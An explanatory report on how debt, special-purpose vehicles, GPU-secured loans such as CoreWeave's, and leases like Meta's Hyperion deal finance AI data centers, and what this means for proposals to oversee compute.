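# Debt financing of GPU data centers and what it means for compute oversight

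## How debt pays for AI data centers, and what compute oversight is

AI companies need very large amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, specialized chips made mainly by Nvidia. A training run, the computation that produces a model, may use tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The finished model also needs chips to answer its users, which is called inference. The chips sit in data centers that can cost billions of dollars each, and borrowed money now pays for a growing share of these data centers.

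Many researchers and some governments also see compute as the best place to supervise AI from. Compute oversight means their efforts to know about, set conditions on or limit the use of large amounts of compute. Financiers and policy researchers have mostly written about debt financing and compute oversight separately, but both subjects concern the same buildings and chips. A loan can change who owns a chip, who may use it, and who loses money when it stands idle.

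### What a campus costs

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, a plausible size for a site that trains AI models. A campus that size draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission lines and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, assuming that training GPUs fill 70% of the capacity (140 megawatts) and cost $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, of which 68% is for computing equipment.

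Hardware takes so much of the budget because modern chips are expensive for the space they occupy. A server rack in an older data center drew 5 to 10 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs can draw more than 100 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling, so operators have to pipe liquid to the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, each 100 kilowatts of GPU capacity requires about $4 million of equipment and about $1.1 million of building. The 140 megawatts could power roughly 1,400 such racks, or 100,000 GPUs. The two-thirds share depends on the 70% assumption. If GPUs filled the whole campus, hardware would be about three-quarters of the cost.

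Lending for AI data centers is awkward because most of the money buys chips, the part that ages fastest. Chips lose value as better ones arrive, while a building and its grid connection can last for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that loans against chips carry more risk of obsolescence than loans against aircraft, the usual comparison.

Developers have announced or planned as much as 200 gigawatts of new US capacity for 2026–2032, which would cost about $8.2 trillion at the same prices. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this would be roughly 2.8% of GDP a year, compared with 2.4% for American railroads between 1865 and 1890. Many announced projects never get built, so the $8.2 trillion is better read as an upper limit.

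### Why even the richest companies borrow

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. They used to pay for data centers largely from what their businesses earned. When a company's free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in minus capital spending) turns negative, it has to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow.

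In the third quarter of 2026 it turned negative at three of the four biggest spenders. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and put their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, set those plans beside the cash:

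| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | about $170 billion |

Amazon had the sharpest swing. Its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The other companies' figures need careful reading. Alphabet's includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of stockpiling its own AI chips, called TPUs, to sell to customers. Microsoft spent less than planned partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which made its quarter look better.

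Credit analysts do not expect the gap to close soon. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projects negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX). *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P expects no recovery before 2029. That recovery depends on revenue growth speeding up and spending growth slowing around 2028, as the agency's models generally assume. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an analyst at Arete Research expected four hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. That total looks low given plans to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 alone.

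How much of the money comes from outside? Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers' extra compute would need about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with outside capital supplying more than half. Debt would make up about 40% of the total:

- about $800 billion from private credit, meaning lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets
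- about $200 billion from corporate debt
- about $150 billion from structured finance, in which a bank pools claims on rents or loans and sells slices of the pool to investors

Morgan Stanley's four-year forecast for corporate debt now looks far too low. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, puts hyperscalers' bond issuance at more than $100 billion in 2025. 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, citing Bloomberg data, reports that hyperscalers and data center developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in 2026 by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The Bloomberg count includes developers, so it does not exactly match Morgan Stanley's corporate category. Even so, those ten months of sales were well over one and a half times the four-year forecast.

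Broader counts vary with what they include. One estimate of AI-related debt issued in 2026 stood at $599 billion in late November, and a Federal Reserve measure exceeded $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $226 billion, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which adds that most of the 2026 borrowers were investment-grade, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. Even the Federal Reserve's figure is incomplete because it leaves out one kind of private placement (debt that a borrower sells directly to a few investors). The Bank of England put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including both existing debt and commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts.

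### Who is involved in a deal

In simple cases, a company such as Amazon sells bonds to pay for data centers and must repay the bondholders whatever happens to any one building. The deals that matter more for oversight use a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one deal that owns the assets and owes the debt.

A developer finds the land and the power and sets up the SPV. Investors, known as sponsors, put in some of the money in return for shares. Lenders provide the rest. A tenant, usually a hyperscaler, signs a long lease before the building is finished, and its rent is what pays the lenders back. Lenders often want more comfort than a lease, so a guarantor promises to cover certain losses if the tenant leaves or the building turns out to be worth less than expected. The tenant may then rent the compute to a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains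 the most capable models. The money runs along one chain:

frontier developer → tenant → SPV → lenders, with a guarantor standing behind the tenant or the SPV

One company can have several of these roles. In the arrangement that BIS calls common, the hyperscaler is the tenant, owns a minority of the SPV and provides guarantees. Some chains also include a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, borrows against the chips themselves.

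These deals are structured this way because of credit. Van Nieuwerburgh observed in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported borrowing on this scale alone. Renting from a hyperscaler in effect lets them benefit from its credit rating.

Who owns the chips varies. Hyperscalers have tended to buy the computing equipment with their own money and have outside lenders finance the buildings and power, where debt often covers 70 to 80% of the value. On the example campus, lenders would provide roughly $2 billion of the $2.6 billion for buildings and power, and the tenant would own the $5.6 billion of hardware outright. Loans secured on GPUs, and leases of GPUs, are newer and extend outside financing to the chips as well.

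A few terms come up in almost every deal:

- **Secured debt** gives the lender a claim on particular assets, which it can seize if the borrower defaults. The lender calls those assets collateral. With **unsecured debt** the lender has only a general claim on the borrower, alongside its other creditors.
- **Recourse** is the lender's right to pursue a parent company or guarantor for whatever the collateral fails to cover. Without it, the lender's claim stops at the SPV.
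- A **covenant** is a promise in the loan agreement, for example to keep a certain amount of cash or not to take on more debt. Breaking it gives the lender rights, up to demanding full repayment, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.
- The **spread** is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A loan at 400 basis points over the benchmark costs 7% when the benchmark is 3%. For most floating-rate loans of this kind the benchmark is SOFR, a US overnight interest rate.

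Secured debt is usually cheaper than unsecured debt from the same borrower, but an SPV is a different borrower from the company that rents its building. The SPV behind Hyperion, a Meta data center, borrowed at 6.58%, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least 100 basis points more than Meta would have paid on its own unsecured bonds. Meta accepted the higher rate to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

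Weaker companies have less choice in how they borrow. According to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026), Morgan Stanley strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans despite higher borrowing costs, but expected lower-rated firms to have more trouble getting unsecured credit. If they are right, more of the sector's hardware will become collateral. S&P Global also described growing concern among some investors over whether covenants, the contract terms that protect lenders, are keeping up with the complexity of the deals.

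### Why researchers want to oversee compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute oversight. Its nineteen authors included OpenAI staff as well as academics. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a finished model is a file that can be stolen. Chips are physical objects, and the paper gives four reasons why that makes them a good point of control.

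A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in a big building. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to sell them or a cloud company can cut off access. They are also countable, so a regulator can write a rule based on the number of chips or calculations. And they come from very few firms. When the paper was written, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data center GPUs. Google's sales of its TPUs to outside customers may since have weakened Nvidia's dominance in chip design.

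Sastry and colleagues expected some regulation of how people use AI models, but thought that regulating use alone would not be enough against the worst risks. One copy of a model can run on relatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy, and a stolen model may end up with people who ignore the law. Training is the stage that governments have a realistic chance of detecting.

The paper also lists weaknesses of its approach. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Small specialized models can be dangerous. Monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets, and whoever controls compute holds a great deal of power. Belfield, one of the paper's authors, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that his own proposals would be "much less motivating" if progress stopped depending on ever larger concentrations of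 chips.

The proposals range from paperwork to a full stop.

Under a reporting threshold, a developer must tell the government about any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. The usual threshold has been 10^26, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If each GPU on the example campus sustained 10^15 calculations a second, a plausible rate for current chips, 100,000 of them would pass the threshold in under two weeks. Belfield expected the notification requirement to expand to include risk assessments before training and perhaps, eventually, official approval.

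**Chip registries.** Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a register records who holds it. Belfield would add random audits.

**Customer checks.** Cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of compute, as banks verify account holders, and report very large jobs.

**Location and usage checks.** A chip reports its approximate location, so officials can notice if it has left the country. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

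**Export controls.** A government requires a license before a company may ship advanced chips to certain countries.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued for the most far-reaching version of compute oversight, an "Off Switch" that would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course is likely to lead to human extinction. Readers who find that far too pessimistic may still want governments to be able to pause development. Barnett and Scher left open which compute governments would have to monitor after a halt began, and how. Governments would also need to know who had been paying for that compute.

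### What the law requires

The law requires much less than this. The United States came closest in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and by the start of 2026 Congress had not passed a replacement. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers, but it had not adopted the requirement when Trump revoked the order.

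Since October 2022, the US government has required licenses to export the most capable AI chips to China and some other countries. The Biden and Trump administrations have both rewritten these rules, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations to report serious safety incidents, and requires the largest of them to publish their safety plans. In December 2025, the Trump administration had directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

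The European Union has more complete rules. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its maker can show otherwise. The maker must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

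The European duties fall on the company that offers the model, and the Californian ones on the company that trains it. Neither law's model rules depend on who owns the data center or who lent the money. The revoked American order also covered hardware, applying to any company that would "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". That wording is simple to apply when one company buys chips, puts them in its own building and trains a model on them. It is much harder to apply when an SPV owns the campus, a hyperscaler leases it, a frontier developer rents the compute, and a group of lenders could one day take over the whole project.

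Debt financing raises three questions for compute oversight. Does debt make training harder to stop, because someone must keep paying for the chips? Does it hide who controls the hardware? Does it give governments new means of control, through lenders and the contracts they write?

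## How a loan secured on GPUs works

CoreWeave's loans give lenders one of the most direct claims on AI chips of any data center debt. Since 2023, the company has paid for many of its GPUs with delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit to lending the full amount at the start and pay it out in stages as the equipment arrives.

CoreWeave is a public company and files its main loan agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan, signed on May 15, 2026, sets out in detail how the loan works, although the company removed the names of the customers and data center sites from the public copy.

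### What the lenders have a claim on

The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, an SPV that CoreWeave owns through a chain of holding companies. (DDTL stands for delayed-draw term loan.) The SPV owns the GPU servers and networking equipment, which are in rented data center space, and holds two contracts under which customers pay for compute. CoreWeave signed one of the contracts itself and then transferred it to the SPV, as it did with an OpenAI contract for an earlier loan.

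Putting the chips and the contracts in one company helps the lenders in two ways. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its other creditors would find it hard to reach the SPV's assets. And a lender that had to step in would take over a working business, with both the customer contracts that bring in revenue and the chips needed to fulfill them.

The lenders' collateral is nearly everything the SPV owns, including its bank accounts, plus all the shares in the SPV. CoreWeave also guarantees this loan, so the lenders can pursue the company for any shortfall. Its guarantee on an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026 covers only specified "bad acts", according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors. In project lending that phrase usually means things like fraud or misuse of the borrower's money. If the customer simply stops paying, the March lenders can claim only the SPV's assets.

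### Drawing the money in stages

CoreWeave could draw on the $3.1 billion until September 30, 2026. For each draw, it had to give five business days' notice, list the servers and purchase orders, and estimate how much the customer contract would earn from those servers. The SPV had to own the equipment, which had to be at the data center or close to it. The halls where the equipment would go had to have insurance, a live power supply, and power contracts lasting as long as the customer's contract. CoreWeave paid a fee of 0.5% a year on money it had not yet drawn.

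These conditions protect lenders from a common problem in the industry, chips sitting in a warehouse because a building has no electricity. They also give the lenders records, before they release any money, of how many servers the SPV is buying, where the servers will go and which customer will use them.

Each draw could cover 71.42% of the cost of the equipment, plus fees. For $100 million of equipment, that is $71.4 million, and CoreWeave has to find the rest. Customers often supply much of it. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay by Data Gravity on the website of the venture capital firm Wing, reports that customers prepay 15–25% of a contract's value when they sign, citing CoreWeave's stock market prospectus.

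The essay also gives the example of a modest cluster of 1,024 GPUs, rented at $3.25 an hour each for four years. The contract is worth about $117 million, so a prepayment of 15–25% would be $17–29 million. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh used for the example campus, roughly $56,000 per GPU including servers and networking, the hardware would cost about $57 million. A loan for 71.42% of that would leave $16 million, which the prepayment would cover. The comparison is rough, since the $3.25 rent may be for an older and cheaper chip, but it shows how a neocloud can buy a cluster with little money of its own. The customer takes on risk by paying for service it has not yet received.

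The customer pays the rest over the life of the contract. According to the same prospectus, 96% of CoreWeave's revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

### Who gets paid first

Customers' payments go into an account over which the lenders can take control. The agreement fixes the order in which the SPV may spend the money:

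1. running costs due in the next 60 days, such as data center rent, electricity and insurance
2. fees and legal costs of the banks that administer the loan
3. interest
4. scheduled repayments of the loan itself
5. a reserve that must hold the next three months' interest and the next month's repayment
6. a locked account, if one of the customer contracts is in serious breach
7. other expenses, including what the SPV owes CoreWeave for managing the equipment
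8. CoreWeave, which can take whatever is left

Lenders let the running costs be paid first because the customer is paying for a working service, which stops if the electricity bill isn't paid. CoreWeave is paid last, and only if the SPV is not in default, has made every payment due and has filled the reserve.

If either party to a customer contract commits a breach serious enough to allow the other to end the contract, the cash left after debt payments and the reserve is held in the locked account until the problem is over. CoreWeave then stops receiving money from the SPV, even if the lenders have received every payment on time.

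Once the drawing period ends, the SPV repays a set percentage of the loan each month, so the debt shrinks as the chips lose value. Anything left is due on November 15, 2031. The SPV pays a premium if it repays early during the first three years.

The interest rate floats, so payments rise when the Federal Reserve raises rates. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* drew attention to this after a rate rise in 2026. A one-percentage-point increase on $3.1 billion costs CoreWeave $31 million a year, unless it has hedged with interest rate swaps, which the agreement allows.

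### What counts as a default

From October 2026, the SPV behind CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan has had to keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35. The ratio compares cash coming in with debt payments due:

coverage ratio = (customer payments received − running costs and administrative fees) ÷ (interest + scheduled repayments)

The SPV calculates the ratio each month over the previous three months. If $100 million of debt payments fell due in that time, it would need $135 million of net cash to meet the covenant. It could lose about 26% of that cash and still pay its lenders in full, but it would break the covenant if the ratio fell below 1.35. A breach therefore gives lenders a warning and some bargaining power well before a missed payment. CoreWeave can repair a breach by putting its own cash into the SPV, which counts as income for the test.

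The $8.5 billion loan has a lower minimum of 1.15, so its lenders accepted a cushion of about 13%.

Events of default include breaking a covenant, missing a payment, defaulting on certain other debts, bankruptcy and a change of control. CoreWeave's filings also list "certain adverse events" affecting the main customer contracts. After a default, the lenders can charge an extra two percentage points of interest on overdue amounts and demand full repayment. Lenders holding more than half of the loan can instead waive the default. CoreWeave's summary of these events does not mention idle chips. The lenders have little reason to care whether the customer is training a model as long as the customer keeps paying.

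### The customer's credit sets the price

CoreWeave's first large chip loan, $2.3 billion in August 2023, was expensive. Two investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone, led the lending, at a cost that Data Gravity puts at 11–14% a year when SOFR was about 5.3%. CoreWeave provided a *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023) on top of the SPV's assets. In May 2024 CoreWeave signed a second agreement through another SPV, this time for $7.5 billion. The later loans are easier to compare, because the company has published their spreads:

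| Loan | Amount | Spread over SOFR | Moody's rating | Customers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4.00 points | – | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | A3 | reportedly Meta |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Ba2 | two, both below investment grade |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | Ba2 | reportedly Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading |

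Including the first two, the series totals $26.6 billion. CoreWeave named OpenAI as the customer for the 2025 loan. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified Meta as the customer for the March loan and put its contracts at $19 billion or more, over twice the size of the loan. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm for the lead banks, described the March deal as the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating.

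CoreWeave agreed its March and May loans less than seven weeks apart, to buy broadly similar hardware, and MUFG and Morgan Stanley were lead banks on both. Yet the May loan has twice the spread and a rating five steps lower on Moody's scale. Once CoreWeave has drawn the full $3.1 billion, the extra 2.25 percentage points will cost it about $70 million a year. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, argues that the difference is mostly due to the customers' credit. He points out that the May lenders charged more even though they also had CoreWeave's guarantee, which should have made their loan cheaper.

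He also gives reasons why the customers may not explain the whole gap. The banks sold the May loan to a wide group of investors who can trade it, while the March loan went privately to institutions such as insurers. These two groups of buyers want different returns. The loans also differ in size, and two loans are a small sample.

Other neoclouds with creditworthy customers also borrow at lower rates. Lambda borrowed $926 million in August 2026 at 3.00 points over SOFR. The loan was rated Baa2, the second-lowest investment grade, and was backed by a contract with an investment-grade customer. Nebius, which has a large Microsoft contract, borrowed $775 million in July at 2.50 points over SOFR. Data Gravity, which collected these figures, reports that small neoclouds without such a customer are still quoted 8 to 9 points, about what CoreWeave paid in 2023.

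Lenders evidently trusted the customer's contract and the equipment more than CoreWeave's own promise to repay. The unsecured notes that CoreWeave sold in April 2026 pay 9.75%, while the fixed-rate part of its March loan cost about 5.9%, even though the March lenders have almost no claim on CoreWeave itself. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the contract from the value of the chips, but the March and May loans had similar chips, which suggests that the contract accounted for most of the collateral's value to lenders.

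These differences matter for CoreWeave because it pays so much interest. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the company's net interest expense in the first quarter of 2026 was $536 million, about a quarter of its revenue.

### Lending past the end of the contracts

In CoreWeave's earlier loans, the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. If the customer paid what it had promised, the lenders would be repaid regardless of what the used GPUs were worth.

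The August 2026 loan, by contrast, runs for about five years, until September 2031, while the contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. When a contract ends, the company can renew it or rent the capacity to someone else, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. Many businesses prefer shorter contracts and pay higher prices for them, so the SPV may earn more in the early years. But repaying the last part of the loan depends on contracts that have not yet been signed.

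A simple example shows how much that changes the lender's position. Suppose that a cluster costs $100 million and the lender advances $70 million at 9%, repaid in equal yearly payments that cover both interest and principal. The payment is

payment = 0.09 × 70 ÷ (1 − 1.09⁻ⁿ)

where n is the number of years and the amounts are in millions of dollars. Over four years this gives $21.6 million a year, and over six years $15.6 million. To get the balance at the end of any year, add 9% interest to the previous balance and subtract the payment:

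| End of year | Owed on the four-year loan | Owed on the six-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54.7 million | $60.7 million |
| 2 | $38.0 million | $50.6 million |
| 3 | $19.8 million | $39.5 million |
| 4 | 0 | $27.4 million |
| 5 | – | $14.3 million |
| 6 | – | 0 |

Now suppose that a four-year customer contract backs the four-year loan, and the customer goes bankrupt after year two. The lender is still owed $38.0 million. If the cluster sells for 30% of its original price, the lender recovers $30 million and loses $8.0 million. If it sells for 50%, the sale brings in $50 million, which repays the debt and leaves $12.0 million.

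The six-year loan is backed by a three-year contract, and this time the customer pays every bill. When the contract ends, the SPV still owes $39.5 million. Selling the GPUs at 30%, for $30 million, would leave the lender $9.5 million short. Selling them at 50%, for $50 million, would repay the loan with $10.5 million left over.

The two results are close, but the first lender depends on the resale price only if a customer fails, while the second depends on the resale price or a new customer even when nothing has gone wrong. A five-year loan with equal payments and a three-year contract, which is closer to CoreWeave's August deal, would still have $31.7 million outstanding when the contract ended. The lender would break even if the chips sold for about 32% of their original price.

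Selling the chips is the lender's last resort, and renting them to a new customer would usually bring in more. If the six-year example began with a coverage ratio of 1.35, the cluster would have earned about $21.1 million a year after running costs. The SPV could still make its payments if a new customer brought in a quarter less than that. The rental price could not fall by a quarter, though, because the cluster's rent and electricity costs would stay the same, so any price cut would reduce net cash by a larger percentage.

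Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts had reached $104 billion by August 2026. The backlog is good evidence of current demand but weaker evidence that customers will renew in 2029, when the contracts behind the August loan will be ending and several newer generations of chips will be competing with the GPUs that secure it. Data Gravity expects the first real test of renewals in 2027, when contracts from 2023 and 2024 begin to expire.

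Investors charged CoreWeave more because of the uncertainty. According to The Energy Mag, the banks first offered the August loan at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar. The final spread was 5.5 points, and press reports put the final price at 97 cents, meaning CoreWeave would receive $97 for every $100 it has to repay. In its announcement, CoreWeave described demand as exceptional and the loan as oversubscribed. That could still be true, since better terms for investors attract more buyers.

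### What compute sells and rents for

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* credits the company with "creating a new asset class". Investors use that term for a group of assets, such as commercial property or corporate bonds, that they can value, compare and trade in similar ways. Compute has some of those features, with a rental price that people can follow but only a patchy market in used chips.

GPU rental prices swing a lot. According to Data Gravity, a GPU rented for about $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Lenders value long take-or-pay contracts because the customer keeps paying the agreed price through such swings. The August lenders are exposed to the market price when each contract ends.

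Several companies now publish GPU prices, including Silicon Data, which has a daily index of the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and estimates rents up to 36 months ahead. In August 2026 it added an estimate of what GPUs are worth, based on the rent it expects them to earn. That estimate is useful to an owner who plans to keep renting out a chip, but a lender that has to sell the chip quickly may get much less.

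CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchange, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on October 5, 2026, subject to regulatory review. The buyer and seller of such a future settle the difference between the agreed price and the later market price in cash. If a neocloud with 1,024 GPUs sells futures at $2.35 per GPU-hour to cover one year, and the market rent falls to $1.70, the futures pay it 65 cents per GPU-hour, or about $5.8 million, which makes up for the lower rent from its customers. If rents rise, it loses money on the futures but earns more from its customers.

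The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, asked the public whether compute has three properties that futures markets usually need. The first is fungibility, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. Barrels of a given grade of oil are much alike, but an hour on a GPU is worth more if the chip sits in a large, well-connected cluster near cheap power. The CFTC also asked whether the industry has agreed on standard units and whether enough people trade compute for prices to be reliable.

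A successful futures market would protect lenders against a fall in GPU rents, but a lender that seized a rack of servers would still have to worry about their condition, their location and the cost of moving them.

There is very little data on used GPU sales. The broadest public dataset that Data Gravity found, from a tracker called CCIR, covers 10,911 chips sold over three years for $26.3 million, about 0.3% of CoreWeave's March loan. The average price was around $2,400 a chip, a small fraction of the price of a current AI GPU, so most of the chips sold were probably older or less powerful models. The dataset does not include private sales. By comparison, Manheim, the auction company whose prices American car lenders use, handles more than five million vehicles a year.

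The missing records also matter for compute oversight. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would need to track chips when they change hands, which nobody can currently do from public data.

Data Gravity estimates that a cluster two or three years old is worth 50–70% of its new price if a buyer takes it over while it is running. A dismantled one is worth 30–50% in a distressed sale, before deducting the cost of installing it elsewhere. These are market estimates based on few actual sales. The balances in the worked example, 38.0% and 39.5% of the original price, fall in the middle of the lower range, so a lender couldn't be confident that a distressed sale of a dismantled cluster would repay the loan.

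Lenders have mostly written their agreements so that they don't depend on the GPUs' resale value. Data Gravity searched the August loan agreement for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value" and found none. The May agreement also limits each draw by what the equipment cost to buy, and doesn't refer to what it would sell for. Even Nvidia, which has guaranteed part of the value of data centers for OpenAI, left its own chips out of the guarantee.

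### Do chips last two, four or six years?

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, which is called depreciation. CoreWeave assumes six years and Nebius four. On $100 million of chips, the annual cost would be $16.7 million under CoreWeave's assumption and $25 million under Nebius's, so the same business would look more profitable under CoreWeave's. Short sellers such as Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, who profit when share prices fall, think the chips' real economic life is two to three years.

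The assumed lifespan of the chips makes a large difference in the six-year example. When the three-year contract ends, the SPV owes $39.5 million. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, the cluster is worth $50 million, which covers the debt. If they lose it over four years, the cluster is worth $25 million and the lender is $14.5 million short. If the short sellers are right, it may be worth almost nothing. None of these values is a market price, and there are too few public sales to show which is right.

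Chips do break down, and Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. But most of the disagreement about how long GPUs last is about money rather than wear. Those who expect a long life argue that an old GPU is cheap to keep running. A modern GPU's share of its rack's power is about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data center rent adds more, but even when GPU rental prices reached their 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, owners had good reason to keep their chips running. Chips that are too slow for the largest training runs can also move to inference.

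GPUs may have a short useful life because space and power are scarce. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity and so can earn more, which means a company waiting years for a grid connection may replace GPUs that still work. If many companies do this at once, used chips will flood a market with only a few thousand recorded sales a year so far, while lenders are trying to sell the chips they have repossessed.

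## Leases and guarantees that separate the user of the hardware from its owner

CoreWeave owns the SPVs that hold its GPUs and runs the hardware itself. In a growing number of deals, however, outside investors own the SPV and an AI company rents the hardware from it. The SPV's lenders depend on that rent, so they want to know who will pay it if the AI company stops, and often that is the company that supplied the chips.

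### How leasing works

A lease gives a tenant the use of an asset for a fixed time in return for rent. Suppose an SPV spends $100 million of investors' money on GPUs and rents them to an AI company for five years. If the investors want an 8% return and expect the chips to be worthless at the end, they need about $25 million a year in rent. If they expect to sell the chips for $20 million then, they need about $21.6 million a year.

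That expected $20 million is the residual value. Counting on it lowers the rent, but the investors lose money if the used chips sell for less. They may ask for a residual value guarantee, in which a financially stronger company promises to make up the difference.

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back from the buyer. The company gets cash at once and keeps using the asset, but it gives up whatever the asset is worth later.

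Companies often sign data center leases years before the building is ready, but they don't record a lease as a liability until it begins. Moody's counted about $662 billion of these commitments at five hyperscalers, according to Fortune (2026). Meta alone had $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026, mostly for data centers and network infrastructure.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

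Meta is building Hyperion, a very large data center campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and 20% by Meta (Meta, 2025). Meta contributed land and half-built facilities, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture. The deal was therefore partly a sale and leaseback.

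Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus once it is finished, under leases that start in 2029. A financing vehicle called Beignet, on Blue Owl's side of the venture, owes the debt. The bond manager PIMCO was the main buyer, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, as Goldman reported in *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (2025).

The leases last only four years, although Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Its firm commitment at the start is about $12.3 billion, less than half of what Beignet borrowed. Few lenders would finance a 20-year project for a tenant that can leave after four, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it owes the venture

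payment = guaranteed amount − market value of the property at that time

or nothing if the property is worth more than the guaranteed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left, and the campus was then worth $18 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. With four-year leases, Meta could leave after years 4, 8, 12 or 16, and the last renewal would run to year 20. This is probably why the guarantee lasts 16 years.

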